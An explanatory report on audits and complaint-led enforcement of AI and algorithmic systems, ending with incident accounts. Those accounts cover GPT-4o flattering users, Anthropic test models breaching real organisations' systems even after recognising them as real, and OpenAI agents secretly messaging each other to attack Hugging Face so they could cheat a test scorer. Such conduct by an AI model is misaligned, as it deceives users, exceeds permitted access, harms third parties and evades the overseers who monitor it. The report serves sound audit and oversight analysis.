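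In 2024, the ICO reported that the tools it had reviewed were meant to support human recruiters, who would make the decisions. Its main finding two years later was that many employers were probably letting such tools make decisions without meaningful human involvement, especially when rejecting candidates. Many did not recognise this, so they had not put in place the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. The earlier audits were limited because developers' documents could accurately describe the intended use of a tool but show little about its actual use. An auditor at the developer's office could read the instructions telling recruiters to treat scores as advice, but could not watch a recruiter with 10,000 applicants for 100 jobs.

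The ICO's *Key findings* notes that this work did not cover outcomes for candidates or describe cases of harm. Together, the two exercises examined the makers and users of recruitment AI but did not measure how many people the tools had wrongly rejected. The ICO expects employers to follow its guidance, and DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) advises readers to treat this as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI. Courts will have to take the code into account, but it is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

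The ICO has since examined several frontier developers, again for data protection. On October 8, 2026, it reported that ten developers of large general-purpose models had made or promised changes after its scrutiny. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The programme began with eleven companies, but the ICO paused its work with X.AI when it opened a formal investigation into Grok, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026).

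The developers' weaknesses resemble those at the recruitment companies. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) lists vague privacy notices, information scattered over several documents, and a lack of detailed assessment of whether safeguards reduced the effect on people's rights. The ICO worked partly from information the developers supplied. It concentrated on five subjects, which included the legal basis for training on personal data and people's right to object, but not whether an agent stays within its permissions.

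The ICO says it has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents, some of which reportedly bypassed protections and got into outside systems. It made these enquiries in response to reports of specific events, as in a complaint audit.

### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

In May 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, reported that three of the nine government algorithms it checked met all the basic requirements and six did not (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). It checked all nine against a single framework, which lists the points to assess, the risk behind each and the questions to ask. The six exposed the government to risks that included bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over the algorithms'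 performance.

A reader can grasp "six out of nine" much faster than 296 recommendations, and can compare it with a later audit that uses the same framework. But an algorithm that fails one requirement counts the same as one that fails most of them. The sample is also so small that, even if the court had drawn it at random from all government algorithms, the true share with a fault could be anywhere from 30% to 93%, at 95% confidence.

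The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) covers public bodies that use algorithms, not the developers that sell them. It gives the example of rent allowance, where algorithms help the government process applications from thousands of tenants. The agency that runs such a scheme is responsible for the result and should know how staff act on the algorithm's output, but it may know much less about how the algorithm works. In an earlier report, the court described a minister who had no information on the quality of one algorithm and referred the auditors to the supplier.

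By contrast, the ICO had good access to the makers but could see little of how their products were used. An audit of Northmere's agent would need evidence from both Northmere and the customer, because Northmere can document the permissions it grants by default, but only the customer can show which extra files and accounts its staff later connected.

In response to the Dutch findings, the state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings and to inform parliament of further measures. Two years later, the court counted at least 120 AI systems in government organisations and found that the organisations had paid little or no attention to the risks of almost half of them, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024). The 2024 work was a broad inventory, whereas the 2022 work examined a few algorithms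 closely, so the two sets of results do not show a trend. The inventory does indicate how many systems an auditor would need to choose from, which the closer audit could not.

### Audits that met the standard and missed its purpose

In the ICO and Dutch audits, inspectors recorded a fault when an organisation fell short of the requirements. A harder case is an organisation that meets the requirements but leaves the underlying question unanswered. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) found this in audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which helps forensic laboratories interpret DNA from crime scenes, including mixtures from several people.

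The software compares two explanations of the DNA. In one, the suspect and perhaps some unknown people left it, and in the other, only unknown people did. Its output is a likelihood ratio,

LR = *P*(DNA evidence | suspect contributed) / *P*(DNA evidence | suspect did not contribute).

A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they didn't. Before running the program, an analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

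Each laboratory must test the software itself before using it in real cases, and the researchers treat this test as an audit. The test is partly meant to identify which kinds of sample the software handles reliably enough, and to limit its use on the rest. Federal courts have excluded results because a sample lay outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another case, the court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

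The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published the standard, ASB 018, in 2020. For every sentence that says a laboratory "shall" do something during its own tests, Jin and colleagues wrote down the most permissive reasonable reading. They then checked five public audit reports, more than 280 pages in all, against this list and found that all five could pass. When they compared the same reports with the standard's stated aims, they found gaps at every stage, from the choice of samples to the final write-up.

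The most important gap is that no laboratory in the five audits used the errors it observed to rule out using the software on any type of DNA sample. The Maryland State Police found a false positive rate as high as 1.3% and a false negative rate as high as 16%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". It had not said beforehand what rate would be too high, so no result could have counted as a failure. Another report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

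The laboratories also tested the software under conditions easier than real casework. Two of them gave it the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate and often gets wrong. When New York's medical examiner used analysts' own estimates, they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives followed. The medical examiner's laboratory suggested that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain odd results, but it did not test this.

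Sample sizes varied without explanation. Maryland used one sample with four contributors to measure whether repeated runs give similar answers, while New York used eight samples with two to five contributors. ASB 018 requires "sufficient" studies but doesn't define the word or require laboratories to define it.

Jin and colleagues trace most of these gaps to the standard's wording. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, and they can do both without measuring anything. The standard also puts accuracy and the analyst's inputs in separate requirements. A laboratory can measure accuracy with perfect inputs, separately show that changing the inputs changes the ratio, and satisfy both requirements without finding out how often a realistic mistake produces a wrong answer. The researchers mention similar worries about New York City's Local Law 144, under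 which a bias audit can comply and still be incomplete.

Several features of the study make its result look worse than it might be in practice. The researchers deliberately chose the most lenient reading, and an accreditation body might be stricter. Only the Maryland report claims to follow ASB 018, and three of the five reports predate that standard. All five concern STRmix, which about 90 American laboratories use, and most of those laboratories have published nothing. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, which gives them unusual knowledge of it and possibly a stake in the debate. The study shows that a laboratory could comply with the standard without establishing where STRmix's results stop being reliable, but it does not show that the program gives unreliable results in court.

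That narrower claim seems well supported, because anyone can check the wording against the reports. The three older reports strengthen it in one respect, because if laboratories already met the standard before it existed, it cannot have required much new from them.

A promise in Northmere's safety framework to "consider" the results of capability tests before each release would have the same flaw. Staff could discuss a bad result and release the model anyway, and an auditor would still have to mark the item as met. To make the item worth checking, Northmere would have to state before the test which result would stop the release.

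### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover

Companies that sell AI to other businesses are more likely to show customers a certificate or an accountant's report than a government audit, which they rarely share. The two most relevant documents are the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the SOC 2 report.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. It requires the organisation to assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The organisation must also explain which of the possible controls listed in an annex it applies and why it leaves out the others. An outside certification body reviews all this, normally with a lighter check each year and a full renewal every third year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that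 it had been certified.

The certificate covers a company's management system, not any particular model. An auditor can find that the company has a process for deciding how strong its filters should be, assigns someone to run it and reviews the results. The standard sets no minimum share of attacks that the filters must block, so two certified companies could choose very different levels of protection.

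SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. An accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers only how the controls were designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, usually several months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered Type 2 reports to business customers.

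A good Type 2 report is in some ways closer to Northmere's checklist than anything the ICO published. The auditor draws samples, describes the test of each control and lists the exceptions, and a customer can read all of it, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement. The report is useful evidence of whether a developer promptly removes former employees' access to customer data. But its criteria are meant for any company that handles other people's data, and they do not cover whether the model will help a user make a weapon or whether an agent will obey instructions hidden in an email.

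The audited company describes the system that the auditor will examine and selects the controls meant to meet the criteria. A report on a developer's business service may therefore leave out its free product and its unreleased models. This makes the description of the scope worth reading before the auditor's opinion.

### A favourable assessment of Facebook

An outside assessor can also examine the right subject and miss a serious problem. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order requiring an independent professional to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the programme for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

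During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned from press reports that an app developer had passed data about Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The public did not learn how many people were involved until March 2018. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's charges that it had violated the 2012 order.

The app had collected most of the data before the two-year period began, so PwC could not have prevented the loss. But Facebook's response and its supervision of other apps fell within that period. PwC assessed a privacy programme that Facebook had designed and described, and controls can work as described even while a partner misuses data it obtained through an approved channel.

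The FTC's 2019 order suggests it thought the assessments had relied too much on what Facebook's managers said. The order requires the assessor to gather facts, draw samples and run tests independently, and prohibits relying primarily on managers' assertions. It also gave the FTC the power to approve and remove the assessor. Illinois's law gives officials no such power over the auditors that frontier developers hire.

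### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous author or group using the name DeepDelver alleged that many SOC 2 reports, unlike PwC's work at Facebook, are not real assessments. The accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certificates. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accuses the company of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for audit firms that then approved them with little or no scrutiny. Nobody has proved the accusations in court.

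Corporate Compliance Insights' *SOC 2 broken Delve scandal shows* reports that the accusers worked from a leaked spreadsheet and compared 494 SOC 2 reports. They say 493 were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors, with only the customer's name and logo changed.

Delve denies the claims. It says it does not issue the reports, independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and what its accusers call pre-filled evidence was standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

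Similar wording alone is weak evidence of fraud, because small software companies often use the same cloud services and controls, and auditors in every field reuse text. The allegation that somebody wrote the conclusions in advance is much more serious. If it is true, the reports contain no independent judgement, and a customer who relied on one learned nothing about the company's security. Timestamps showing when the auditor received each piece of evidence and wrote each conclusion would largely settle the matter.

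The accusations against Delve, whether or not they are true, depend on comparing hundreds of reports, much like the evidence of false pollution readings in Gujarat. Someone with a single report would have had trouble noticing anything wrong. A regulator that collected unredacted copies of every audit report on AI developers could make such comparisons routinely. There are too few frontier developers for the method to work well on them, but it could cover the many smaller companies that build products on their models.

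### Faults on record and faults that never appear

The published audits most often record faults that an inspector can see by comparing two documents, or a document with an employee's account. They include missing or outdated risk assessments, vague contracts, unclear responsibility, data kept longer than promised, and tests without a stated pass mark. These faults matter because nobody at a company can enforce a limit that it never set. In the ICO's case studies, candidates lost privacy because two organisations each left a duty to the other.

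Only the genotyping reports give error rates, because those laboratories ran the software on samples for which they knew the right answer. The weakness in this group was what the laboratories did with the results. The ICO and the Dutch court published no comparable error rates for the systems they audited.

None of these audits records an attacker getting past a content filter, an agent exceeding its permissions, an abusive customer returning under a new account, a rollback that restored a model without its safeguards, or a model with a dangerous ability that its developer had overlooked. This is not evidence that such faults are rare. The ICO excluded generative AI from its recruitment audits, the Dutch court examined government algorithms, and the forensic laboratories tested a program that interprets DNA. The ICO's work on large models did involve companies with filters and agents, but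 its questions were about personal data.

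## What complaint-led enforcement found and missed

New York City has relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, its law on bias audits of hiring software, since enforcement began in July 2023. In two years, it received hardly any. State auditors who rechecked some of the city's work found far more possible violations than the city had.

### A law that waits for applicants

The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor measure the tool's bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. It must also publish a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500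 per violation per day.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

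The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the work, and took an "education-first" approach (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), the department waits for complaints because the law does not empower it to investigate on its own initiative. But the State Comptroller's auditors found that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors must be right about at least some checks, because nobody needs special powers to read an employer's website. It is less clear whether the department could make an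 employer hand over an unpublished audit.

### Where the complaints went

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the city had received no complaints under the law fourteen months after enforcement began. The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance site's guide to the law, says the city received two complaints in that period.

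The state's auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to RiskTemplate, three of the 12 calls went to the right place, eight went to the state labour department, and one ended with advice to take the complaint to the employer. With so few calls, the true share of misdirected calls could be between 43% and 95%, at 95% confidence, but even 43% would be a serious fault in a system that depends on complaints.

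The city also kept poor records. Timko and Schmidt report that it did not log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and that its files lacked details of the complaints and their outcomes. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) reports that the department had never checked whether its intake worked. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its complaint system would have produced little evidence even if non-compliance had been common.

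Lost calls cannot explain most of the missing complaints, however. If three in four calls were lost and two complaints arrived, people made only about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. Most people with grounds to complain must have given up before calling or never known they had grounds.

Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who writes about hiring software, told Columbia News Service that applicants who are rejected or hear nothing do not know why. The law tries to address this by requiring employers to notify candidates, but an employer that illegally sends no notice also keeps applicants from learning that they could complain. Applicants who do get a notice can see only their own result, while the kind of bias the law measures is visible only across hundreds of applicants. Applicants also have little to gain from complaining, since the law gives them no right to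 sue and a fine on the employer would not get them the job.

The New York City Comptroller (2025), a separate office from the state comptroller's, found, however, that anonymous complaints to the same 311 hotline drive almost all enforcement of the city's building code. Residents can see or hear many building problems, and they know which building to report.

### The same 32 companies, checked twice

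The department carried out one review without waiting for complaints. It checked what 32 companies had posted, all of which researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as having published bias audits, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. A single company may account for several of the 17, so the count does not show that more than half of the companies were at fault. The violations are also only potential. Timko and Schmidt say the department declined to investigate them all, though it may look at some. A full investigation might clear some of the companies, but the city's count would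 be right only if the state's auditors were wrong about nearly all of the 17.

The state's auditors covered more of the law's requirements. The department had a formal procedure for such reviews, an "Enforcement Workbook", and could consult the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither when deciding on possible violations. The department's staff were new to the subject, unlike King County's restaurant inspectors, who knew their rules by heart, and the evidence was on public websites, so a checklist would probably have helped.

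The state's auditors also looked for leads that did not depend on applicants. They searched discrimination cases and complaints filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Federal Trade Commission for companies that might be selling or using such tools. This matters because the 32 companies were unusual in having published something, and checking them again could not reveal an employer that had ignored the law altogether.

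The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, and more help from the technology office. It cited limited resources in refusing to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits under the law and could gain from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings. The city council has since ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees (*A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

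### Why a missing audit need not be a breach

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The researchers say nobody can know whether the 95% broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might use one in a way the law does not cover, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might email the notice after someone applies, which the students could not have seen because they sent no applications. But it might also have never heard of the law, or have decided to keep an unfavourable audit to itself. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit or notice breaks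 the law.

The definition of a covered tool causes much of this uncertainty. Two employers can use identical software, but only an employer that gives the score more weight than any other factor has to pay for an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it does. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. An outsider looking at those jobs could not tell whether the employer had stopped using the tools or was hiding an audit.

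In companion interviews, several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The researchers suggest that lawyers may consider a fine under Local Law 144 less risky than publishing figures that someone could use in a discrimination suit. At $1,500 a day, a single continuous violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a large discrimination case can cost much more. Withholding an audit is even safer when the agency waits for complaints, because applicants are unlikely to know that the audit exists.

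Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit each year, but for 25 reports from 2023, they found only 13 successors from 2024. They knew of no enforcement action by the city when they published in 2025.

### Problems in the audits that employers posted

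An applicant who finds an audit can seldom judge it. Some auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few real records. In at least one case, according to Gerchick and colleagues, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit may meet a paperwork requirement, but it cannot show how the tool treats real people.

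Missing information about applicants is a more common problem, and 83% of the audits had some. If *x* applicants did not state their sex or race, and a group has *a* known applicants of whom *s* advanced, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

Suppose that 50 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If they all advanced instead, the women's rate would be 60%, higher than the men's. On this basis, Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. That assumes all the missing applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. If the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure drops to 28%, which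 is still large given how favourably employers and vendors have described these audits.

Pooling results from many jobs can also conceal bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between ratios pooled across jobs and ratios for each job. For example, a tool might screen 100 men and 100 women for each of two jobs, advancing 50 men and 25 women for the first and 25 men and 50 women for the second. The pooled ratio would be 1.0, although each job's ratio would be 0.5. Applicants could not discover this from the published summary, so the agency would have to ask for the separate figures. The paper recommends that agencies monitor the market more actively.

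### Matters that no form lists

Complaints can still raise problems that bias audits cannot detect. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) includes a complaint that the group Real Women in Trucking filed against Meta in 2022, alleging that Meta's software chose who saw job advertisements partly by gender and age. The paper lists the complaint as pending, so the allegation remains unproven. A Local Law 144 audit would not have examined it, because those audits do not measure age bias and count only people who applied, which leaves out anyone who never saw the advertisement.

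Investigators can also find faults they weren't looking for. In 2019, New York's financial regulator investigated allegations that the software behind Apple's credit card discriminated against women. It found no evidence of deliberate discrimination but found deficiencies in customer service and transparency. An auditor using a bias checklist would have recorded a pass and might never have asked how the company treated customers who questioned their credit limits.

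### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

Outsiders' complaints about a frontier developer usually have to start from what the developer publishes. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 in connection with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Among other things, the law bars developers from making misleading statements about compliance with their safety frameworks.

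OpenAI's framework requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said the model had reached the high-risk threshold but OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

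A routine auditor who accepted OpenAI's reading would have had no reason to record a finding. The Midas Project could question that reading using only published documents, which is an advantage of complaints from outside groups. But its complaint depends on the meaning of one sentence, and public documents may not be enough to settle that. An investigator would want the drafts and minutes from when OpenAI wrote the framework, and records of the autonomy tests it ran before the release, none of which the Midas Project has the power to demand. If staff had already been using the narrower reading for months, OpenAI's defence would be much stronger. A clarification published alongside the model is weaker evidence, because by then the company knew which reading it needed.

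### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see things that outsiders cannot, but they also have more to lose. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack.

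Korbak wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with the outside investigators. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the company had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

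OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of October 9, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the breach of trust went beyond what they had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to working with them.

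The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and companies often keep such matters private, partly to protect the people they dismiss. The employees may not know everything the investigation found. An independent reviewer could make progress with the policy as it stood at the time, a record of what each person shared, and any instructions the employees had received about working with METR.

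The effect on other staff does not depend on who is right. Wang wrote that people still at OpenAI would conclude that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. She is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a measure of how OpenAI's staff reacted. But her prediction is plausible, because colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell how to avoid it. A cautious employee may tell an outside auditor less, even about matters the company wants the auditor to hear.

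Whistleblower laws may not protect employees who raise concerns with a private evaluator, because these laws typically cover reports to particular recipients, such as a government agency or a manager. An employee who took a concern to California's attorney general could therefore be safer than one who mentioned it to METR during a joint investigation.

### What a complaint channel needs

People can complain about an AI system only if they know it has affected them. From October 2027, Connecticut's SB 5 will require employers to tell applicants the name and purpose of a hiring tool, the data it uses and whom to contact. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, it will not require employers to explain the main reasons for a rejection. Applicants will therefore know which tool was used, but may not know whether they have grounds for a complaint.

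AI developers have a harder task because their products may harm people who were never customers. KJZZ reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations whose systems they affected. These notices help only if the developer finds the activity first. A filter failure may not have harmed anyone yet, so complaints about it have to come from staff.

Staff need to know in advance what they may tell an outside evaluator. Northmere could state in writing that anyone involved in an audit may discuss control settings, test results and incidents with a named evaluator, but not model weights or customers' messages. If Northmere dismissed someone who had recently raised a concern, it would have to give its reasons in writing to that person and a reviewer outside management. It could still dismiss someone for a real leak, but would have to identify the leak.

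Whoever receives complaints should rank them by severity rather than number. Otherwise, 200 customers annoyed about suspended accounts will come ahead of one engineer who says that monitoring is off. An allegation about any item marked critical on Northmere's form should reach an inspector within a day. Complaint numbers can also distort where penalties fall. The New York City Comptroller found that seven of the city's ten districts with the highest building fines were in low-income communities. Buildings there may be in worse condition, or neighbours may report them more often, and an agency that inspects only in response to complaints cannot tell which. Random checks where no one has complained would help, as would rereading some of the complaints that staff dismissed. A dozen test calls every few months would show whether complaints are getting through.

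Finally, investigators must be able to look beyond the complaint. If an applicant reports that an employer sent no notice, they should be able to ask what other tools the employer uses and see audits it never published. They should also check other employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers had posted audit reports with apparently identical results. Most of these reports covered one vendor's tools, so a fault in one company's hiring may well exist at the others. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and employment agencies, not on software vendors, so the city could trace a shared fault across employers but could not use this law to make the vendor fix it.

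## Incidents in which controls existed but failed

Developers who investigate their own incidents can explain which safeguard they relied on and why it failed, whereas people who complain about a failure usually see only its result. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such explanations for several failures between April 2025 and July 2026. Neither company compared its failures with an audit checklist, so every judgement here about whether a routine checklist item would have exposed a weakness is an inference from the published facts.

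### A release review with no test for flattery

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a fault known as sycophancy. It also supported users' delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025).

The update had gone through a substantial release review, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, as well as safety tests that could block a launch. Experts tried the model by hand, and a small number of users tried it in ChatGPT. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response. The company later called this the wrong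 decision.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, but this model behaved badly toward ordinary users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. But the company's research on related problems was not yet part of the release process.

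The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened another training signal that had limited flattery.

Users complained widely, and by Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's own monitoring also clearly showed the problem. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and started a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Item 10 on Northmere's form allows one hour, so OpenAI would have failed it, although a faster rollback might have caused new faults.

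This update would probably have passed Northmere's release-gate item, because the tests and approvals came before the launch. A better item would require the company to list each behaviour its published rules discourage, the test for it, and the result that would stop a release. An inspector could then have found the missing test without guessing that flattery would be the next problem. But the list might also have revealed dozens of other missing tests, with little to indicate that this one was the most urgent.

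The inspector could also have looked for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved concern, as Gomez and colleagues recommend, but the experts' doubts would have counted only if someone had written them down. The faulty version was in use for about five days, so a yearly audit would almost certainly have come too late for the people who used it, though it could have helped with the next release. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such behaviour even when the only evidence is qualitative, and an auditor can check whether it has ever done so.

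### Test environments with an open connection

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve hidden data. Irregular, an outside testing firm, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

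The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was online. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

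Anthropic found the three incidents in its own records, but only after OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look. On July 23, it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped its cyber tests. By the next day it had identified all three, and on July 27 it contacted the organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had existed for about three months before anyone at Anthropic recognised it.

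A routine checklist item would probably have exposed this weakness if the checklist covered test environments that contractors run. The inspector would only need to try loading an outside website from a machine inside the environment. Anthropic lists a careful check of every internet connection among the measures that could have prevented the breaches. An item that asked only whether the environment was isolated would have missed the fault, because the written instructions described it as isolated and both companies believed them.

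Reading a random sample of test runs would have been a poor substitute for testing the connection directly. Only six of the 141,006 runs led to a breach, so a sample of 60 would have had about a 0.3% chance of including one, and a sample of 3,000 about a 12% chance. The inspector might have found runs in which a model reached the internet without doing harm, but a direct test would have been much quicker.

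These models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic gives its customers, because a test with filters on cannot measure what the model itself can do. Anthropic concedes that this is safe only when the environment is properly contained. On a form that lists controls separately, an inspector might record the missing filters as an approved exception and the isolation as sound, without noticing that safety now depended on the isolation alone. When a control has an approved exception, the inspector should test whatever is meant to replace it more thoroughly.

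A fault at one contractor can also affect several developers. OpenAI reports that its models, too, were able to reach the public internet during tests because of a misconfigured environment at Irregular. An auditor who examined only each developer's own servers would have missed the problem at both companies.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure to train the models properly. That fits the wrong network setting, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and that did not make it stop. An inspector who confirmed that Irregular had closed the connection would have learned nothing about whether the next model would behave better.

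### Agents that were supposed to work alone

OpenAI also ran cybersecurity tests with its usual customer safeguards switched off. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but could use an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents were not supposed to communicate with each other. OpenAI had security monitoring on its research network. It also had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

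Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through the package service, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, 2026. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

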